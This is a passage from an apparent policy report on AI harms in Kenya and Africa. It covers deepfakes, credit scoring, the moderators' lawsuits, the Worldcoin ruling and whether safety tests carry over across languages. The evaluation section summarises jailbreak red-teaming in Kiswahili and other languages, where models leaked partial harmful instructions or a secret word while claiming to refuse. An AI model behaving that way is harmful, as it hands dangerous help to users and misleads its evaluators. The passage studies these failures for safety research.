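Kenya has better options, because its courts do rule against the state and its Data Protection Act of 2019 already requires impact assessments. An assessment of the police network would have recorded who may search the footage and for what purpose, though it would not have stopped an abduction. A prohibition on identifying people at lawful protests would address the alleged harm more directly, but someone outside the police would still need to read the search logs.

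### Synthetic media and automated accounts in elections

Campaigns can use AI to fake a recording, write comments in bulk or run accounts that appear to belong to real voters. Disclosure is usually the missing safeguard, so voters can't tell who is behind the material. The effects on votes are very hard to measure, and none of the African cases below includes such a measurement.

The evidence of harm from AI in Kenya's 2022 election is thin. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. They cite only a BBC article, published a month before the vote, about false claims over academic qualifications. False stories did circulate during the campaign, but the article doesn't support the claims about altered audio or ethnic tensions.

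The use of AI in Ghana's 2024 presidential election is better documented because the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model the campaigners used. In February 2025, the company reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation in Ghana. Segun and colleagues explain that the group had used ChatGPT to generate comments on its own social media posts. This is good evidence that the group tried to influence voters, but there is no evidence that it succeeded. The only remedy was the ban, which OpenAI imposed under its own rules rather than Ghanaian law.

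In Kenya, the strongest evidence comes from the June 2024 tax protests rather than an election. Tombe and Kilungu attribute the pro-government social media accounts active during the protests to the state. Many of the accounts were only weeks old and posted within minutes of each other, and some had AI-generated photographs of young Africans as profile pictures. This is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who paid for it, so the state's role remains a plausible allegation.

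Opponents of the government also used AI. In one widely shared deepfake, President William Ruto appeared to admit that he had "failed to rule this country". Other activists built a chatbot that explained the 300-page finance bill clause by clause, and used AI translation to reach people in rural areas. A blanket ban on AI in political communication would have covered the chatbot as well as the fake accounts.

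The gravest harm in a Kenyan court case about online content is the killing of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, which involved no synthetic media. In October 2021, a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was then at war with the Ethiopian government. Other users called him a snake and urged action. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

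His son Abrham Meareg, fellow Ethiopian Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation, are suing Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred during the war. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

The murder and the posts are facts, but the court has to decide whether Facebook's ranking system contributed to the death. Segun and colleagues attribute part of the wartime hatred to deepfakes and AI-generated posts, but a ban on deepfakes would not have protected Meareg. A conditional rule might have done so if it had required the company to employ enough moderators in Ethiopian languages and to remove threats against named people within hours.

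Kenya's next general election is in August 2027, so any AI harm to that vote is still a forecast, and the experience of 2024 is the best guide to what may happen. Kenya's AI bill would add criminal penalties for deepfakes, but such penalties are easier to use against a student who mocks the president than against a network run by the government itself. A narrower ban on public bodies secretly operating or paying for accounts that pose as citizens would fit the evidence better. The organisers of the Global Call include a similar red line, against AI that passes itself off as human, among their examples.

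Platforms would have to help with enforcement. Meta and X can see when each account was created and which posts are identical, while an election official in Nairobi usually can't. An agreement before the campaign to give officials access to that information would do more for the 2027 vote than a new offence that prosecutors apply afterwards. A ban on covert state accounts would also need an enforcer independent of the government, such as a court that can order platforms to hand over records.

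### Credit scores and identity schemes

Credit scoring is probably the most widespread of the poorly documented harms. Orembo describes systems that "quietly exclude informal workers from finance", but she names no lender and gives no figures. Her account is plausible. Digital lenders typically predict repayment from phone and mobile-money records, because many market traders and casual labourers have no payslip. If the software treats irregular income as a sign of unreliability, the lender refuses the applicant without explaining why.

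Researchers could test this by comparing refusals with actual repayment. If informal workers who narrowly obtained a loan repaid more often than salaried workers with the same score, the lender would be holding informal workers to a higher standard. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the lender unfairly excluded an applicant or correctly predicted that they could not afford the loan, and some applicants are better off being refused.

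A ban on automated credit scoring would be a poor remedy because it would push lenders back to payslips and collateral, which exclude the same workers. The red line against social scoring would not help either, since it is aimed at general judgements of a person's conduct rather than a lender's estimate of repayment. A better rule would allow scoring on the condition that lenders give their main reasons, correct wrong data and let a person review the decision.

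Kenyan law already contains part of that rule. The Data Protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and lets them ask for reconsideration. But a borrower who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to use this right. To improve enforcement, the regulator could start by inspecting lenders without waiting for complaints. Orembo's related example, an automated welfare system with no avenue for appeal, needs the same remedy more urgently, because a claimant who loses a benefit can't apply to another provider.

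Kenya's government planned a national digital identity register called Huduma Namba, which would hold citizens' biometric data. According to EPIC, the High Court paused it because no law in force could guarantee the security of data held by the state and its corporate partners, and because the government had no means of ensuring that the system would not exclude groups that officials had historically marginalised. The court also ordered a data protection impact assessment, and the government appealed.

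Most of the harm in this case had not yet happened, but the court was right to act on the risk. People who already struggle to get identity papers would have had little chance of repairing the damage once schools, clinics and banks required the new number. According to civil society groups, the High Court ruled in 2021 that the state had illegally skipped the impact assessment, but by then the state had already issued Huduma cards.

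A ban on digital identity would be excessive, since many people without papers want a recognised identity. Allowing it on conditions worked reasonably well in the Huduma case, because the judges could stop the scheme until the government met the conditions. A narrower prohibition could protect people who refuse to enrol or can't, by barring public offices from denying medical care, schooling or food aid solely because a person lacks a digital identity. Officials would find this easier to apply than a general duty of fairness, and a person turned away from a clinic could prove a breach without knowing anything about the software.

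### Content moderators and data labellers in Nairobi

Nairobi became a centre for social media content moderation and AI data labelling. Content moderators review posts that users or software have flagged and remove those that break the platform's rules. Data labellers sort and tag text, images and video so that developers can train AI models on them. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, moderated Facebook posts for Meta from 2019 to 2023 and labelled data for Meta and OpenAI.

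CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that some workers earned as little as $2 an hour. Sama has replied that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Both statements about pay can be true because the minimum wage is very low. Meta requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and provide trained practitioners on site, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

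The two sides disagree more directly about mental health care. Former moderators described watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, for hours at a time and without enough access to counsellors. In December 2024, their lawyers filed reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The diagnoses are stronger evidence than personal testimony, but Kanyanya examined people who were already suing, so his findings can't show how common the disorder is among all moderators. The companies have not yet tested the diagnoses at trial.

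Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, brought the first case in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and retaliation for trying to form a union. When Meta closed the Sama operation in early 2023, over 200 people lost their jobs, and many foreign workers also lost their work permits, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. About 185 of them sued (reports range from 183 to 187). They claim the redundancies were unlawful and that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, followed Meta's instructions not to hire them.

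| Date | Step in the two cases |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Motaung sues Meta and Sama |
| February 2023 | The labour court rules that he can sue Meta in Kenya |
| March 2023 | The dismissed moderators sue Meta, Sama and Majorel |
| April 2023 | The labour court rules that they can sue Meta too |
| October 2023 | Settlement talks collapse |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal dismisses Meta's appeals on jurisdiction |
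| February 2026 | The labour court postpones rulings in both cases |
| April 2026 | The labour court orders company officials to testify |
| October 2026 | The moderators' case is before the labour court again |

So far the moderators have mainly won on jurisdiction. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it had no operations in the country and did not employ the moderators. The courts rejected this argument twice, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Had Meta won, a company could have directed work in Kenya through a contractor and been answerable for it only in California or Ireland, where few Kenyan workers could afford to sue. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, called the ruling a wake-up call for technology companies, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

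The appeal judges allowed the moderators' case to go to trial without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. They said the lawfulness of the redundancies "is a matter for determination during the hearing", as TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reported. They also overturned an interim order that had suspended the dismissals and required the companies to keep paying salaries, so the moderators lost income that might have supported them until the trial.

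The April 2026 order was also procedural, although headlines presented it as a victory for the moderators. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, Meta director Laura O'Hanlon must be cross-examined on a statement she made for the company. One petitioner told the outlet that the moderators were receiving no mental health care and that most were getting worse. When the case returned to court on 19 October 2026, the allegations still included forced labour, trafficking and deliberate psychological harm, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). More than four years after Motaung sued, the court has not ruled on any of these allegations.

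Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the layoffs, but the government worries about losing such contracts. Gathimba argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side.

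A new prohibition would add little here, because Kenyan law already forbids forced labour and human trafficking in all circumstances. If the allegations are true, the state failed to enforce an existing red line. If the court rejects the trafficking claim but accepts that the work injured people, the missing rule is one that allows the work only under certain conditions, such as limited hours of exposure to violent material, counsellors who are independent of the employer, and treatment that continues after the contract ends.

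It would also have to make the client jointly responsible, since Meta sets the work and Sama runs the office. Banning human moderation altogether would be a mistake because more of the violent material would probably reach the public. Companies can also avoid a single country's conditions fairly easily. Meta told a news agency in 2023 that its moderators worked at more than 20 sites around the world, so it could move the work to a cheaper one. Common standards across several African countries would make this harder, as would a rule in the countries where clients have their headquarters.

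### Biometric data and the Worldcoin ruling

Worldcoin offered people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their eyes. Operators recorded iris and facial images with a device called the Orb, and the project used the images to create a digital proof that the user was a unique human. In Kenya, the reward was worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. Two companies called Tools for Humanity, one American and one German, ran the project with partners in the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Nairobi.

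The Data Protection Commissioner, Kenya's privacy regulator, discovered the collection in March 2022 and in June ordered the American company to restrict it. In September, the company's lawyers replied by email that their clients would continue. The authorities halted the project only in August 2023, after a more public launch, and the regulator cancelled the companies' registration the next month. The Katiba Institute and four other organisations took the matter to court.

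In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled for the applicants on 5 May 2025. She found that the Worldcoin companies and their local agent had processed biometric data without proper registration or an adequate impact assessment. They had also used the Orb without the technical approval Kenya requires for communications equipment, and there was no evidence that they had met the conditions for sending personal data abroad.

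Kenyan law requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and her most important finding was that the payments undermined all three. People who badly needed the money were less free to refuse, and operators sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms for them. She described the tokens as an attempt to get around data protection law "by luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She added that one consent could not cover a broad and indefinite range of uses.

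Because a court made these findings, the unlawful collection is better established than almost any other harm described above. It violated the constitutional right to privacy. The judge did not find that anyone had used the scans for fraud or surveillance, which were still only risks. Those risks were serious because people whose iris data is stolen cannot change their irises as they would a password.

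The judge quashed the decision to collect the data and gave the companies seven days to destroy it under the regulator's supervision. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reported that the regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment and three and a half years after the regulator's first order to restrict the work. Nora Mbagathi of the Katiba Institute welcomed it as a message to those who treat Africans as a source of data to extract.

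The court stopped the practice completely, but its order is not a red line because Worldcoin could lawfully start scanning eyes again if it met certain conditions. It must complete an adequate impact assessment before collecting biometric data in Kenya, and the overseas foundation and its partners must register. It also may not rely on consent obtained by offering its cryptocurrency. Only this last condition resembles an absolute prohibition, and it covers one payment method used by one group of companies.

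The judge made two procedural rulings that future claimants could use against an AI developer. The Data Protection Act allows only people whose data is at stake to complain to the regulator, but she let civil society organisations go directly to the High Court, so they could sue without first finding a victim who is willing to do so. She also held that judges can issue these orders against private companies that violate constitutional rights.

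If paying for biometric data had been banned outright, the regulator would have had a simpler case in 2022, because it would have had to prove only that the companies offered money for scans. Instead, the companies could argue that they had submitted an impact assessment and were still discussing its contents. But an outright ban would also stop researchers from paying volunteers for face or voice recordings, which developers need to make their systems work for Africans. An exception for supervised research would solve this problem, but the ban would no longer be absolute.

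Kenya could have prevented most of the harm under its existing law, which already required registration, impact assessment and free consent. The regulator had identified the breach more than a year before the authorities shut the project down. The main failure was that nobody enforced the June 2022 order. A power to suspend the collection immediately, with daily fines for any company that continued, would probably have protected more people than a stricter ban enforced just as slowly.

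Enforcement is harder when people can't see their data being collected. CIPIT reports that Meta has taken public posts from its platforms since 2007 to train AI, and that only users in the European Union could opt out. Kenyan users saw no device and signed no form, so they had little reason to complain. CIPIT also finds Kenya's Copyright Act unclear on whether developers may train AI on protected works without permission. Parliament could settle that with a conditional rule, such as a right to opt out or a duty to share the benefits. The regulator could then ask Meta for the kind of assessment the court demanded of Worldcoin.

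## Why safety tests designed elsewhere miss failures in African settings

Police cameras and loan scores can do harm while working as intended, but other harms happen because a model fails, for example by recommending the wrong dose to a nurse or giving a criminal usable instructions. Developers use safety evaluations to find these failures, but they design these tests mostly in English and for conditions in rich countries. An African health ministry that relies on the results therefore has little evidence about how the model will behave in its clinics. The same gap weakens red lines, because a ban on a dangerous behaviour works only if someone can detect that behaviour in every language people use.

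### From the threat to the pass mark

Evaluators typically choose a threat, write prompts that should reveal it, grade the model's answers and compare the score with a pass mark. Each step can go wrong when the model is used in a small Kenyan clinic. This is a realistic case. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's work on a clinical assistant with Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, and a $50 million plan by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

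Designing a safety test starts with choosing which threats to test for. The largest developers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that carries out AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have defined the worst outcomes as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These categories don't cover a nurse who follows an AI's bad advice about a feverish child. Yet that mistake is more dangerous where staff are scarce, because there may be nobody to catch it. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage.

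Evaluators then write the prompts, and if they write them only in polished English, they miss the way many Kenyans switch between Kiswahili and English within a sentence. The prompts also reflect the diseases and crimes that evaluators know. A child's fever is much more likely to mean malaria near Lake Victoria than in London, but only about 1 percent of the world's health data comes from Africa, according to Ireri and colleagues. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might involve mobile money and a local language. Safeguards designed around email and bank cards could miss it.

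A safety test can produce thousands of answers, so evaluators often use a second language model to grade them. If that model is weak in Kiswahili, it can mistake a polite refusal for compliance, or accept an answer that begins with a warning and then gives harmful advice. Incoherent answers can also pass as safe, and although one about explosives harms nobody, one about a child's medicine might cause harm.

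A safety test's pass mark for a dangerous ability is usually a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model triggers extra duties or a halt. For ordinary errors, the pass mark is a tolerable error rate, which depends on who is there to catch the errors. If a clinical assistant gives dangerous advice to 1 patient in 100 and a doctor catches nine in ten of those errors, 1 patient in 1,000 is at risk. In a clinic without a doctor, the same model puts 1 patient in 100 at risk. A remote reviewer may not solve the problem, since only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity.

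Orembo extends this point to institutions, arguing that safety frameworks tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press that can hold a company accountable once a failure is disclosed. The United Nations' Scientific Panel concludes that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and environment, not just the model.

Some safety test results carry over from one country to another. If a model can explain in English how to make a nerve agent, it can do so in Nairobi as well as in London, so nobody needs to repeat that test in Kenya. Results about what a model refuses to do, or about how people act on its answers, carry over much less well.

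### The case for African evaluations

Ireri and colleagues call this problem the portability gap. They argue that it matters most where infrastructure is fragile and interdependent, because a failure can spread, for instance from the power grid to hospitals and water supplies. They reviewed existing research and built a framework for future tests, but did not evaluate any models.

A definition of severe risk that starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in losses would ignore smaller losses that could ruin Kenya. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of Britain's annual output but 150 percent of Kenya's. One proposal is to count as severe any AI-related disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5 percent of its GDP.

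That would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the continent's smallest economy. The change is sensible, but it helps the smallest countries most. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses $1 billion, or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. For Kenya, that is stricter than the proposal. A treaty could use whichever figure is lower.

To find the risks that could cause such losses, Ireri and colleagues examine the hazard (the source of danger), the vulnerability that lets it do damage, and people's exposure to it. They illustrate this with the global campaign against malaria that began in 1955, which used much the same methods everywhere. These methods succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health services were weaker and the affected area was larger.

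The researchers also require that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. These requirements keep the work manageable, but they exclude harms such as lenders gradually shutting informal workers out of credit, or a translation error that kills patients one at a time. The framework therefore brings African conditions into the debate about catastrophic risk, but does little to address the everyday harms that concern Orembo.

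Ireri and colleagues also propose ways to anticipate AI threats under local constraints. Researchers with little money can start from similar past events, such as infrastructure failures or health emergencies, and adjust for what is new about AI. Where technical expertise is scarce, AI specialists can estimate what a model will be able to do, while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate the local consequences. Threat assessments still need to consider people without internet access, because AI-written incitement can reach them by radio or text message.

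The researchers recommend system-theoretic process analysis for weak states. In this method, analysts map everyone and everything meant to keep a system under control and ask how each could fail. In a clinic, a slow connection might prevent a supervisor from stopping an AI agent, or a power cut might disable an alarm. The usual remedy of keeping a human in charge is then unreliable, so the system needs to fail safely on its own.

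Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ireri and colleagues find no distinctly African form of it, since developers use the same training methods and model designs everywhere. But unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose a flaw that earlier tests missed. A flaw that first appears in Lagos could later appear in London, so developers have their own reason to test in Africa.

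The paper recommends that developers adopt economic thresholds relative to a country's size and design tests with African institutions, many of which cannot afford to run them alone. It also recommends that African governments write evaluation requirements into their AI laws and strategies, in proportion to the risk. Researchers can add local prompts and conditions to open-source tools such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, instead of building everything from scratch. Where local data is missing, the paper suggests that frontier models could generate some of the test scenarios. These scenarios are a weak substitute for local data, because a model's errors about Kenyan clinics will carry over into the tests it writes.

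### The joint test that included Kiswahili

The network of AI safety institutes has tested safeguards in an African language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes an exercise that Singapore's institute led with government bodies from Kenya, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, South Korea, Britain and the European Union. The exercise ran up to February 2025.

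The team tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and labelled them A and B in the results without disclosing which was which. The English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. The institutes translated all or part of this set into each of nine other languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. A third model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

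On average, 85.1 percent of model A's answers and 73.7 percent of model B's were acceptable. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean.

| Language | Disagreement between AI judge and human reviewers | Other findings |
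|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | About half of jailbreaking answers acceptable for at least one model; results of the two models up to 31 points apart |
| English | 5% or less | Weaker on privacy than other languages |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Some answers warned the user, then gave partly harmful instructions |
| Malay | 5% or less | Same pattern as Cantonese; some answers drifted into similar languages |
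| Korean | 6.7% | About half of jailbreaking answers acceptable for at least one model |
| French | 8.3% | Models tended to avoid blunt refusals |
| Farsi | 8.9% | More invented or incoherent answers |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Some answers warned the user, then gave partly harmful instructions |
| Telugu | 15.0% | More invented or incoherent answers |
| Japanese | 18.9% | About half of jailbreaking answers acceptable for at least one model |

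Japanese and Korean speakers live in rich countries and have plenty of digital text, so poverty and scarce data cannot fully explain the weakness. The 31-point difference between the models in Kiswahili is larger than the usual gap between English and other languages. A Kenyan hospital might gain more from choosing the right model than from waiting for all models to improve, but it could not use the English scores to identify that model.

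Kenya's team described the Kiswahili failures without giving percentages. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Others gave part of the harmful information before refusing, and in one case the model disclosed a secret word while stating that it would not. The AI judge failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

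Given these errors, the low rate of disagreement for Kiswahili is less reassuring than it looks. Japan's team noted that the human reviewers could see the AI judge's verdict, which may have influenced their own. Most languages also had few reviewers, each language was tested in a single run, and the prompts were translations that sometimes kept foreign names and references. Vij and colleagues reasonably call the findings indicative. The exercise shows more about how to run such a test than about how safe any current model is in Kiswahili.

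### Newer evidence on safeguards

Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. A more recent project, the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, has addressed the problem of translated prompts. Supported by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, it contains 4,216 verified tests in African languages and mixtures of languages. The organisers selected them from more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, which 320 participants submitted through Zindi, an online community of data scientists.

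The number of tests does not show how often models fail. The collection is useful because developers can now run the same tests on each new model and publish the failure rates. In 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed similar shared tests in more than 25 African languages as part of an early warning system.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, cites the joint test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and warns that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. The warning carries some weight because the developers have no obvious interest in exaggerating the weakness of their own safeguards.

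This problem also affects the behaviours at the centre of most red-line proposals. Suppose a government bans models that help people make biological weapons, and a developer shows that its model refuses in English. If the model helps in another language, the developer has not met the standard, and the danger extends beyond the places where people speak that language. Supporters of a global red line therefore have reason to want African-language tests even if they care only about catastrophe.

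### Antibiotics translated as insecticides

The best-known health care example comes from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the Scientific Panel, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. It has also turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides", which might well lead a patient to refuse treatment.

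The Panel does not report how often such errors occur or whether they have injured anyone, so its examples show that the danger exists but not how large it is. These errors also came from translation, which evaluators would have no reason to check when testing whether a model will help with weapons or escape human control.

Translation errors in Tigrinya have several known causes. Most studies of Tigrinya translation have used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a survey of the field. Developers often leave the language out of multilingual translation models. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) adds that models can confuse it with Amharic, which has the same script but a different grammar and vocabulary.

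In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found that translation errors were most common in sentences with medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language or a different word order. Their attempts to reduce the clinical risk by intervening before translation did not work when the underlying translation model was poor, so a clinic cannot rely on rewording its leaflets to get safe translations from a bad system.

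Developers also can't easily check for these errors. *OpenWHO* (2025) describes a shortage of health texts with reliable translations to compare a system's output against, and one of the few existing collections covers only five African languages.

The Panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language and culture unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for that language and culture. This is a condition for use rather than a red line. The conclusion is reasonable, although some of its evidence is old. The Panel cites a 2024 study, alongside the work of Nigatu and colleagues, to support its statement that models currently produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little data. The Panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

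### Whether newer models will close the gap

Special tests may prove unnecessary. As models improve, they may get better at applying what they learn in one language to another, until they are as safe in Kiswahili as in English without any particular effort. The joint test gives this view some support, because both of its models stayed fairly close to their English results in every language, even though one officially supported only English.

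Other recent evidence points the other way. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, published in May 2026, tested models on four clinical tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. Performance fell consistently from the languages with the most data to those with the least. The Scientific Panel also reports that the gap between English and other languages is growing in mental health care. But the clinical study included no African language, and neither source compares successive models on the same African-language test.

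A model's fluency in Kiswahili could also improve faster than its safety training. A model that barely understands the language cannot give good instructions for a crime in it, but a more fluent one can. Newer models could therefore become more dangerous to Kiswahili speakers even as they become more useful to them.

A repeated test could settle whether AI models need separate safety tests in African languages. Native speakers would write matching prompts in English, Kiswahili, Hausa, Amharic and Tigrinya, and keep them private so that developers could not train on them. Evaluators would run the prompts several times on each new model from the same companies. Reviewers would grade the answers without knowing which model produced them or how an AI judge had graded them. If the safety gap with English shrank to less than the normal variation between runs, even in languages the developers had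 not worked on, separate tests would add little. If the gap closed for Kiswahili but not for Tigrinya, regulators would know to require separate tests for Tigrinya.

Even if AI assistants were equally fluent in local languages, doctors and electricity would still be in short supply. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but the Panel notes that an existing care network made sure patients received follow-up treatment. To find out whether an assistant is safe in Kenya, researchers would need to compare patients' outcomes when it is used with their outcomes under the care they get now, both in clinics that have a doctor and reliable power and in clinics that don't. Where there is no doctor, even an assistant that makes mistakes could be better than nothing, and a ministry that prohibited it because of those mistakes might leave patients worse off.

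## Whether limits on the most capable models serve African interests

An African government has to decide how to use a small number of AI specialists. These specialists could press for red lines on frontier models at the United Nations, or they could inspect lenders, test clinical software and argue with the police about cameras. The disagreement is about whether the dangers of frontier models should come first. Few people on either side think these models are harmless, and even Orembo, a sharp critic of the current safety agenda, takes their dangers seriously.

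### From deployment risk to priorities

Orembo's argument has four premises:

1. Deployment risks come from the relations between a system, the institution that runs it and the people it affects.
2. Those relations differ between countries, even when the model is identical.
3. Weak institutions make deployment harms harder to prevent and repair.
4. International safety work, including that of the AI safety institutes, mostly measures model risk.

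She concludes that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm in Africa that nobody has measured. The premises support this conclusion. Her example of an automated welfare system with no avenue for appeal is a good one, because the problem is the lack of a tribunal, which no test of the model would reveal.

It doesn't follow that limits on frontier models should wait. A car that passes its brake test can still be dangerous on an unlit road, but that is no reason to abolish the test. A critic who wants the limits to wait must also argue either that work on frontier models takes attention and money away from addressing deployment harms, or that limiting those models would do Africans little good.

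### What safety researchers study

Conference papers give some evidence on whether frontier safety crowds out other work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. "Safety" meant research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" meant research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. In a second pass, a model checked whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper and recorded its methods, evidence and any harm to people it mentioned.

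| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Accepted in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Accepted in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. These results support Orembo's premise that safety researchers measure models but seldom study how people use them.

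The evidence that safety displaced other research is much weaker. Ethics papers kept a fairly steady share of all accepted papers while safety grew, although their share at the technical conferences fell to 4.2 percent in 2025. Only 28 safety papers were about catastrophic risks (biological risk, deception, control and tests for dangerous capabilities), compared with 761 on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Ethics researchers have also paid little attention to countries like Kenya, since only 42 of their papers were mainly about Global South or decolonial perspectives.

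Silva measured whether abstracts mention race, not how much attention researchers give to African countries. A paper on hate speech in Amharic might never use the word "race". Silva acknowledges that part of the contrast arises because the definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics. The collection also excludes preprints and industry reports, where AI companies publish much of their testing for dangerous capabilities.

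Silva's review of the companies' own safety frameworks is more relevant to red lines, because these frameworks determine when a developer must add safeguards or stop. Most contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. The exceptions are the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the Canadian developer Cohere's. Under most of the others, a developer would probably not be in breach if its model served Black patients much worse than other patients.

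### Whether safety is a luxury

The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu said in 2025 that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while it lacks electricity. A milder version of this view is that governments can reasonably postpone AI safety until they have met more basic needs.

Iluobe and Selvan give two replies. First, they argue that the most important risks are already present, since disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have begun and dependence on foreign technology is growing. Second, they argue that the trade-off between safety and development is "largely artificial" and partly a product of politics, because large technology companies influence what governments treat as urgent.

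The first reply is a good argument against postponing all AI regulation, but most of its examples are deployment harms, so it supports Orembo's priorities more than it supports frontier red lines. Only its point about dependence concerns the longer term. The second reply explains why ministers may undervalue safety, but a ministry with three AI lawyers still has to choose what they work on.

Critics of the frontier agenda also argue that present harms are certain while catastrophes are speculative. But a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a certain small one, which is why people insure their houses. Some advocates of frontier safety go too far the other way. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the Global Call, as saying in 2023 that no other issue matters once everyone is extinct. By that reasoning, almost any chance of extinction would justify neglecting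 every present harm.

The argument from certainty is more persuasive when it is about the results of government action. Kenya's data protection commissioner can stop a lender in Nairobi from misusing data, but nobody knows whether a Kenyan diplomat can change what a developer in California does. But supporting a red line at the United Nations takes a few officials, far fewer than the department needed to inspect hundreds of lenders, so a government could do a modest amount of this diplomacy without giving up much inspection.

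### Whether limits would cut off useful technology

Another objection is that restrictions on powerful models would deprive Africans of tools they need. According to The Future Society, some participants at the London meeting on red lines warned that AI providers might avoid regions with strict rules, leaving people there without the benefits. US export controls are meant to slow China's progress, but *An Open Door*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, warns that they could also make it harder for developing countries to build their own systems. Computing is already expensive for Africans. According to Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, one Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI, cost the equivalent of 75 percent of GDP per person in Kenya and 22 percent in South Africa.

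Export controls aren't red lines, however, because they let some buyers have a chip and deny it to others. A provider's threat to withdraw is mainly a problem for a country that acts alone, because the provider would gain nothing by leaving Kenya if the same prohibition applied everywhere.

How much a limit would hurt Africans also depends on what it prohibits. A clinic loses nothing if its AI assistant refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a ban on models that can improve themselves could delay a generation of useful systems. Strict release rules would most restrict the open-weight models that African leaders want, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

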